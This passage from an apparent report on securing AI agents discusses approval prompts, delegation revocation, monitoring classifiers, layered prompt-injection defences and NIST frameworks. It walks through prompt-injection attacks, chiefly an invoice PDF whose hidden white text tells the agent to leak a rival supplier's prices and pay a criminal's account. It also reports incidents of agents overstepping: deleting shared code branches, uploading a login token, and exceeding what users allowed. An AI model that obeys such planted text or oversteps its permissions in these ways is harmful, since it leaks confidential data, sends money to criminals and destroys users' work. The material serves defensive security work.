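To test the controls separately from the model's own resistance, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, the controls cut the success rate of data theft to zero in all four environments. They cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulation, such as altering a scheduled payment, from 90.5% to 12.1%. The agents' task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved requests, and by 13.9 points when the system refused everything that needed approval.

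The list of combinations has to be complete. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the system blocked all 544 attempts at data theft with the full list, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing. Even the full list didn't stop 60.4% of the attacks meant to cause direct harm, because they needed only a single permitted action.

The invoice agent needs one of these forbidden pairs of actions, reading contracts and emailing suppliers. Muruaga lets the declared task override a forbidden pair, but this would also let the agent email a rival's prices, because the rule considers only the types of action and ignores whose contract the agent read. An attacker can also get around the rule by having the agent read the contract in one session and send it in the next, since the history covers only one session.

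### VERA: withdrawing one delegation

Suppose the company's invoice agent and purchasing agent both delegate work to a translation agent, which passes difficult documents to a specialist agent at another company. The first company then withdraws the invoice agent's delegation. If its software cuts off every agent further down the chain, the purchasing agent loses access to the translation agent, even though it is still authorized to use it.

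If the purchasing agent had never delegated anything, both the translator and the outside specialist should lose their authority. But software that searches only the company's own records would stop at the translator and leave the specialist active.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct set of agents to cut off as

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the network of delegations, e is the withdrawn delegation, and reach(G) is the set of agents whose authority can be traced back to a trusted starting point. The formula gives the agents that lose this connection when e is withdrawn.

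When the company withdraws several delegations together, the software must remove them all before it calculates which agents still have authority. If it checks the translator's two delegations separately, the other one appears intact each time, so the translator keeps its authority. In random networks, combining the results of separate checks missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority in about 21% of cases.

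The team replayed 1,960 withdrawals in workflows built with LangGraph. Cutting off everything further down gave the right answer 35.7% of the time, and searching only one company's records did so 49.0% of the time. VERA was always right, largely because its own formula defined the right answer. The signatures provide more independent evidence. An outside verifier, working without a central server, accepted all 500 genuine proofs and rejected all 760 forged or incomplete ones.

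VERA assumes that one surviving delegation is enough, so it doesn't suit payments that need two approvals. It also assumes that companies honestly sign complete lists of the delegations they accept. VERA leaves delivery of the revocation to another system, and the outside specialist can keep working until the notice arrives. The translator keeps its authority through the purchasing agent, so another control has to stop it from finishing the invoice agent's job.

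### Approving a particular action

A company can also require a person to approve some actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes triggers such as known dangerous patterns and rules that users write. Muruaga instead calculates an impact score:

impact = w₁ × irreversibility + w₂ × extent of damage + w₃ × data sensitivity

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the system requests approval when the score exceeds a threshold. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, a payment rated 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.6 and needs approval. A contract search rated 0, 0.1 and 0.8 scores 0.3 and goes ahead.

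A clerk's approval should apply only to the call the clerk saw. Muruaga's system issues a single-use token containing a hash of the action, its target and its arguments. If the agent changes the amount from €4,800 to €48,000 after the clerk clicks "approve", the hash no longer matches and the system refuses the call.

An approval can also rely on outdated information. A manager may approve a purchase without knowing that another agent has spent the budget while the request was waiting. Checking the budget again prevents overspending but can waste the manager's time. In one of Peng and Wu's tests with competing requests, rechecking invalidated every pending approval, whereas reserving the money while requests awaited approval preserved them all. Reservations should expire, or a forgotten request could tie up the budget for weeks.

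The information shown to the reviewer also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks harmless, so the reviewer needs to know how the agent made the file.

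The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Original instruction and full history as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
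| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they were expecting to judge requests. When the software behind that screen blocked actions by itself, malicious runs that caused harm fell from 110 of 240 to 13.

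### How often people click "approve"

People tend to grant agents broad permissions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users often allowed either too much or too little. In a study described by Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*, about 95% of participants let an agent share data automatically at least once. After the agent made mistakes, the share choosing "share always" fell only from about 83% to 74%.

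Developers who use Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them.

In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, but that wouldn't explain the decline during a session.

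Other studies found that people approve harmful requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% to 67% of the prompts for actions that went beyond the task, depending on the setup. Writing their own rules in advance did not help. In the first randomised group, those rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving actions one by one.

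*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

NIST's *Back to the Future* compares this fatigue with attacks on login systems. An attacker with a stolen password sends repeated login requests to the victim's phone until the victim approves one to make the requests stop. An unexpected login request at midnight is suspicious, but a dangerous agent request is harder to notice because it arrives among routine ones during work the user started.

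### Fewer decisions, or a different reviewer

Having the clerk approve a whole plan can reduce the number of prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests they read plans more carefully. They may also reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

A useful plan for the invoice agent would list twelve invoices, their total and the rule that payments go only to accounts on file. The decision point must then hold the agent to those terms, or the agent could depart from the plan after approval. The agent can't plan for requests in emails it hasn't read, so it would have to return to the clerk when something new came up.

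Another way is to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a model decides whether an action is irreversible, harmful or likely to affect others, and requests approval if it is unsure. Sending an email needs approval, but typing a harmless search doesn't. This would remove most approval prompts for a research agent. The invoice agent sends hundreds of emails a day, so its company would probably let routine templates through and require approval only for free text.

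Claude Code's auto mode replaces most human approvals with a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, so neither a persuasive agent nor a malicious web page can influence it directly. A quick check flags doubtful actions, then a slower one reconsiders them. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to return to the user.

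In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions from real internal use. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had done more than the user had allowed. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to, for example by treating "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

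In the later experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. Willison accepts that this is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% would still get through. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August, and by November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

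Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts per model succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the reviewer's effectiveness, because only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without any safeguards. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For the invoice agent, an automated reviewer could handle routine emails while a clerk approves unusual payments, and the fixed limits would apply to both.

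### What stopping can still achieve

An alert from the SIEM can trigger a stop automatically, and disabling the agent's identity prevents it from getting new tokens. Neither step cancels work that another system has already accepted. Zhou and Zhang stress that the effect of revoking permission depends on how far an operation has progressed:

| Stage | What the company can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
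| Before the request | Withdraw the grant, so that the decision point refuses the call | Data that the agent has already read |
| During the request | Ask the finance system to cancel it | An uncertain outcome until that system confirms |
| After payment | Ask the supplier for a refund | A loss if the supplier refuses |
| After disclosure | Block further messages and warn the affected suppliers | The recipient's knowledge of the prices |

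Scheduled payments are easy to overlook when shutting down an agent. If the agent schedules a payment for the 31st and is shut down on the 12th, the finance system will still pay unless somebody cancels the payment there. The delay also gives the company 19 days after the shutdown to catch a mistaken payment. The company could create a shorter window for email by holding outgoing messages for ten minutes.

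Rolling back a database change can restore the earlier data exactly, but the company can reverse a completed payment only through another transaction, which needs its own authorisation. One of Retinraj's attacks uses a false error message to try to make the agent reverse a valid operation, so permission to pay shouldn't include permission to refund. If the company doesn't know whether the first payment went through, it should find out before trying to reverse it.

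### The deleted branches

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents took actions that nobody intended. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. In an example adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued the delete command. Anthropic says the user may have meant only the local copies. It attributes incidents like this to overeager models rather than to an attacker.

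An approval prompt listing the branches by name would have let the user correct the misunderstanding, while a prompt showing only the pattern might not have. A rule limiting the agent to its own branch would have blocked the deletion without a prompt. Anthropic doesn't report whether its engineers recovered the branches. In Git, a colleague who still has a copy of a deleted branch can usually put it back on the server.

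The same log records an agent uploading an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. Even if the uploaded file is deleted, someone may already have copied the token, so the safe response is to cancel the token and issue a new one.

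## Combining the controls, and whether existing frameworks are enough

A company that runs the invoice agent will use many of these controls at once, and no single party operates them all. Suppose the company bought the agent from an outside developer and rents its finance system from a cloud vendor. The path from the clerk's request to a payment or an email would then look like this:

| Point on the path | Control | Who operates it |
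|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Posture scan, fixed tool versions | The company |
| The clerk makes a request | Login and delegated token | The company, through its identity provider |
| The invoice arrives | File checks and injection filter at the gateway | The company |
| The model reads and plans | Model's own resistance, label tracking | The agent's developer, with labels and policies from the company |
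| The model proposes a call | Argument checks, access policy, shared budget | The company |
| The call is unusual | Human approval | The company, on a screen that the developer built |
| The call leaves the agent | Sandbox and firewall | The company |
| The call arrives | Token check, the service's own rules, operation key | The receiving service |
| Afterwards | SIEM alerts, shutdown | The company, using logs from all three |

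Some of these controls need two parties to cooperate. For example, the developer's code creates the operation key, but the finance system has to recognise it. The company can write rules on where contract data may go, but it can't enforce them inside the agent unless the developer's program records the source of each piece of text.

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies is written for developers, vendors and operators of agents. It has no section for the services that agents call, so the company should probably settle points like the operation key in its contract with the finance vendor. The guidance also recommends that company policies define who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk.

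### One malicious invoice, control by control

Suppose a criminal has taken over the packaging supplier's email account and can read anything sent to the supplier's registered address. The criminal sends an invoice for €4,800 that matches a real delivery but gives a new bank account. The PDF also contains an instruction, in white text, for the agent to look up the prices of a rival, supplier 118250, and include them in its reply.

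1. The posture tool scanned the agent's settings last night, before the invoice existed. It reported that the agent can read private data, read outside text and send messages, which the company has accepted as an exception. Without these scans, the company might not notice a contract server that accepts callers without a token, and an attacker who could reach that server wouldn't need the agent.
2. The clerk logs in. The identity provider sees a known clerk and a registered agent, and issues a five-minute token for scheduling payments. The invoice plays no part in this decision. If the agent used a shared key instead, the attack would go the same way, but investigators would struggle to establish who had acted.
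3. The gateway sees an email from a registered supplier, so its check on the sender passes. It discards text that a person couldn't see, which removes the request for the rival's prices. The new bank account is visible and stays in. If the gateway misses the white text, both parts of the attack reach the model.
4. The model sees the clerk's instruction and the invoice as one text. It may ignore the hidden request. If it doesn't, it proposes a search for the rival's contract, an email containing the prices and a payment to the new account.
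5. The label tracker sees where each value came from. It refuses the payment because an outside email supplied the account number, and it refuses the email because supplier 104872 may not read the rival's contract. If someone has labelled the contract store wrongly, the email goes on to the next check.
6. The policy decision point sees the clerk, the agent and the arguments of each call. It allows the search, because the agent may read contracts, and the email, because the address is the registered one. It refuses the payment because the account differs from the one on file. If the criminal persuaded somebody to change the file last week, the payment passes.
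7. The company requires approval for emails in free text, so the clerk sees this one. A prompt that only names the recipient gives the clerk no reason to refuse, while one that states that the message contains another supplier's prices does. If the clerk approves it, no later control on the path is likely to stop the email.
8. The firewall sees the email tool connecting to the company's mail server and allows it. A broken firewall would make no difference to this attack. It would matter if the white text had told the agent to upload the contract to an outside website.
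9. The finance system sees a valid token and a payment request. If it looks up the bank account by supplier number, it ignores the criminal's number and pays the real supplier. If it accepts the number in the call, and the earlier checks have failed, it schedules a payment to the criminal.
10. The SIEM sees the agent open one supplier's contract and then write to another supplier, and it raises an alert. The email has probably gone by then, but the company can still cancel the scheduled payment. If nobody reads the alert, the company will learn about the payment when the real supplier asks for its money. It may never learn about the prices.

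The token check and the firewall approve every step of both thefts, so fewer controls protect the company than the list contains.

Some controls also depend on the same information. If the account check in step 6 and the finance system's lookup in step 9 both use the company's supplier file, one false entry in that file defeats both.

### When miss rates multiply

Suppose three controls each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attacks, or 1 in 1,000. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, all three miss 10%, and the second and third controls add no protection. Real combinations usually fall between these two cases.

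*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested five layers of control on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that searched each action's text for patterns. The other four were language models that read the same text and judged whether to block the action.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected to miss together if independent | Actually missed together |
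|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge failed almost independently, while the two judges often failed on the same actions. Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

P is the share of harmful actions that the combination misses, and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2.1, so this pair works like two layers.

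A layer that performs well alone may add nothing when combined with other controls. Yang added a pack of cloud-security rules to the fixed rules, which cut the miss rate of the fixed rules from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the pack caught no action that any group of three judges had missed.

The value of another layer also depends on what happens to doubtful cases. Yang tested adding either the fixed rules or the fourth judge to each possible group of three judges. When a referral to a human counted as a miss, the rules caught a total of 86 actions that the groups had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22. When a referral counted as a catch, the totals were 31 and 21. Human reviewers approve some unsafe requests, so results for most companies would probably fall between those two ways of counting.

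These figures don't predict how well combined controls would stop an attacker who adapts, because nobody tried to evade the controls. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the fixed rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a test set covering areas they weren't written for, such as cloud identity. A layer that misses half of all attacks only halves the number that get through, even if its errors are independent of the other layers' errors.

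*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found similar dependence among seven defences against jailbreaks. Most of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were harder to block than others. Four of the seven defences also passed on the undefended model's own response to nearly every attack prompt in a shared set. A company could find out which layers do nothing by testing each combination against a run with no defences.

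Adding filters can also increase false alarms. If three filters each flag 1% of harmless invoices, and they flag different ones, together they flag 3%. For the invoice agent, that means 12 wrongly held invoices a day instead of the four with one filter.

### Measuring whole combinations

Layers can also interfere with each other. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, ran 13 defences against prompt injection alone and in ordered combinations of up to four. The main test used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, with 40 ordinary runs and 240 attacks for each of 66 set-ups. These are the results without defences and with four of the pairs:

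| Defences | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Average time without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% | 63.8% | 15.2 seconds |
| Delimiters around outside text, and a limit on available tools | 0.4% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 22.6 seconds |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) and PromptArmor | 2.9% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 545.6 seconds |
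| Paraphrasing, and extraction of relevant text | 11.3% | 50.0% | 46.3% | 250.4 seconds |
| TaskShield (checks tool calls) and CommandSans (removes command-like text) | 0% | 50.0% | 46.3% | 934.7 seconds |

The pair that limited the agent's tools did best overall. It let through one attack in 240 and completed one fewer of the 40 ordinary tasks than the undefended agent. TaskShield and CommandSans stopped every attack, but at 935 seconds per invoice, an agent would need about 104 hours to process one day's mail of 400 invoices.

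The researchers then combined Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only two of the 40 ordinary tasks, a failure that a company measuring only attacks would have missed.

Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between the defences. One defence might reword text that the next needed in its original form, or delete the evidence that justified a tool call. Added markers sometimes corrupted file identifiers. In the invoice agent, a filter that put markers inside an invoice number could make the argument check reject every invoice.

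Repairing the handovers between defences raised task completion from 5% to 35%, still with no successful attacks. The team also turned its repairs into general rules and gave them to OpenAI's Codex, which used them to fix six combinations it hadn't seen. With these fixes, completion of ordinary tasks was 100%, compared with 85.4% when Codex had only the source code.

When attackers tailored their texts to a particular combination of defences, 8% of attacks succeeded against the four-defence stack and 8% against the pair with limited tools. The two extra layers prevented nearly all the agent's useful work and gave no better protection against these attackers.

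Combined defences can add little delay. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a multi-agent system that signed messages, cleaned text at each handover, restricted privileges and detected unusual behaviour. Together, these defences reduced successful injections from 31.2% to 4.2% and added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second job. The attacks that still succeeded used forms the cleaning step didn't recognise.

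*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that TaskShield could roughly triple running time, while Progent ran faster than an undefended agent. However, it attributes some of this speed to defences that block too much, so a fast defence isn't necessarily an efficient one.

For the invoice agent, these results suggest using a few controls of different kinds, such as an account check, a limit on which contracts the agent can open and one injection filter. Before adding a second filter, the company should test the whole combination on its own invoices, and count the bills the agent fails to pay as well as the attacks the controls stop.

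### The argument for existing frameworks

Companies usually follow a framework, which sets out what a security programme should cover, rather than choosing controls one by one. NIST publishes two that many organisations use. Its Cybersecurity Framework describes broad outcomes, and its SP 800-53 catalogue lists specific controls, such as access limits and logging requirements. People disagree about whether frameworks like these can accommodate agents.

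The Directorate and its partners want companies to manage agents within established frameworks. They argue that an AI system runs on ordinary hardware and software, uses ordinary networks and faces many of the same threats as other IT systems. A company can therefore apply principles it already knows, including access management, monitoring and several layers of defence.

The agencies don't claim that this is enough for every use. They acknowledge that controls designed for people don't always work for agents, and that the relevant tools and standards are immature. They therefore recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and considering whether a simpler system could do the job or whether the company needs the process at all.

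The invoice agent would fail that test because it handles confidential prices and sends money. A company that followed the guidance closely might let an agent extract the amount from each invoice and flag differences from the contract, but leave payment to a clerk. However, the guidance also recommends human approval for high-impact actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk work.

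Industry mostly agrees that the frameworks need extending rather than replacing. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on agent security and received over 500 responses, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026). In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5), Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats, that security concerns are holding back adoption, and that basic security principles remain relevant but need adapting.

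Wallsten and Lam (2026) counted over 80 substantive filings in their review, *Securing AI Agent Systems*. The most common request, made by Amazon, Microsoft and others, was that NIST add material on agents to its existing frameworks. Several filers also wanted at least one fixed enforcement layer outside the model. Yang's measurements support such a layer, because the fixed rules caught many actions that the judges all missed.

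This agreement is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of filers, because many of them sell security products or agents. Wallsten and Lam describe a market divided among model providers, identity vendors, cloud platforms, monitoring tools and sandboxes, much as companies already divide their security tools. A firm in any of these groups benefits if the standard resembles its product. Wallsten and Lam also expect a voluntary standard to become hard to decline once courts, insurers and government buyers treat it as the measure of reasonable care.

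### The argument that identity and permissions can't simply be extended

The main objection is that existing systems control who may use a resource, while the danger from an agent lies in what it does once it has access. Piller (2026), in *Response to NIST Request for Information*, calls perimeter-based access controls "structurally insufficient" for agents that work across time, tools, services and chains of delegation.

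David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies makes the objection more precise in a comment on a NIST blog post about agent identity. A system can identify an agent, verify its credentials and grant it access without establishing that the agent has the authority to take a particular consequential action. Forbes wants the system to check that authority before the action takes effect, and to do nothing if it can't confirm the authority.

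The payment to a supplier on the clerk's hold list is a good example, because the agent's token was valid but the clerk had forbidden the payment.

The reply is that access management can include checks beyond the token. A policy decision point can compare each payment with the hold list, the check Forbes asks for, and companies can build this with existing methods. NIST argues that established identity standards should be the foundation for agents, and points to extensions that carry more detail. Rich Authorization Requests let an agent ask for permission for a specific action instead of a broad scope. Transaction Tokens carry the details of a request along a chain of services, so each service can narrow the authority it passes on.

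This answers the objection when someone can write the rule in advance. It is less convincing when the authority depends on the meaning of a message, such as whether a supplier's email ends a dispute. Neither a token nor the design Forbes proposes can settle that unless someone first records the answer in a form software can check.

In another comment on the post, the company Hushmesh argues that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the organisation behind it, including its administrators, key storage and policy systems. When agents from several companies work together, each company has to trust all the others' arrangements, and the risks accumulate. Hushmesh therefore wants a new foundation in which cryptographic links let outsiders verify these dependencies themselves.

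Single sign-on has always required one system to trust another's administrators, and long chains of agents make this problem worse. Cryptographic links could help an outside company verify who delegated a task and which program carried it out, but they wouldn't reveal that the program had read a malicious invoice.

Piller, Forbes and Hushmesh all have products or companies built on their alternatives, so they have an interest in the old systems being inadequate. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, has the opposite interest. It says the gap is between the detailed control people expect from access systems and what organisations have put in place. On this view, a company that still gives its agents shared keys should fix that before it looks for a new architecture.

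Neither approach would cure prompt injection, which FDD (2026), a US think tank, argues may be impossible to remove completely.

### Incidents without a break-in

Rules for reporting incidents fit agents less well than access rules do. According to Wallsten and Lam, both Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing US definitions don't suit cases in which an authorised agent causes harm. For example, an agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete shared code branches without anyone having stolen a password or entered a system without permission.

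NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) defines a new category, the control incident, that covers some of these cases. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's policies or security measures. The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and ties them to the existing Cybersecurity Framework.

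The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, so the theft of the rival's prices would not be a control incident. The same email might be one if it resulted from the model's own mistake. A company may not know which happened until it has examined the invoice, so it needs one response procedure that covers both.

### What NIST has published so far

NIST plans to adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of controls, mainly through a set of overlays. An overlay selects controls for one kind of system, changes them where necessary and fills in details such as time limits. An overlay for agents might, for example, change the least-privilege control to require a check on every tool call. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* argues that organisations can manage AI risks with methods similar to those they use for any software.

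The 20 October 2026 version of NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, has no draft of such an overlay for agents. It lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as "proposed use cases", and its only draft is an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January. NIST renamed the project that day because a September executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's plan in May included a separate volume on agents, NISTIR 8605D, in a series due between 2026 and early 2027.

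The identity project has advanced somewhat further, though it hasn't produced a guide either. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February and took comments until 2 April. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports over 600 formal responses. The NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. On 27 October it published a second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

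NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments" and refers to a potential project, while Identiverse describes a planned project to demonstrate the technology. The proposed scope includes identity, permissions, delegation and logs, as well as tracking the sources of prompts and data. The project would therefore cover both the old identity standards and some of the newer data controls.

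A company that deploys an invoice agent now has to do this adaptation itself. It can start with the SP 800-53 controls it already applies to its finance system and write down, for each one, what the agent changes, who operates the control and how the company will test it.
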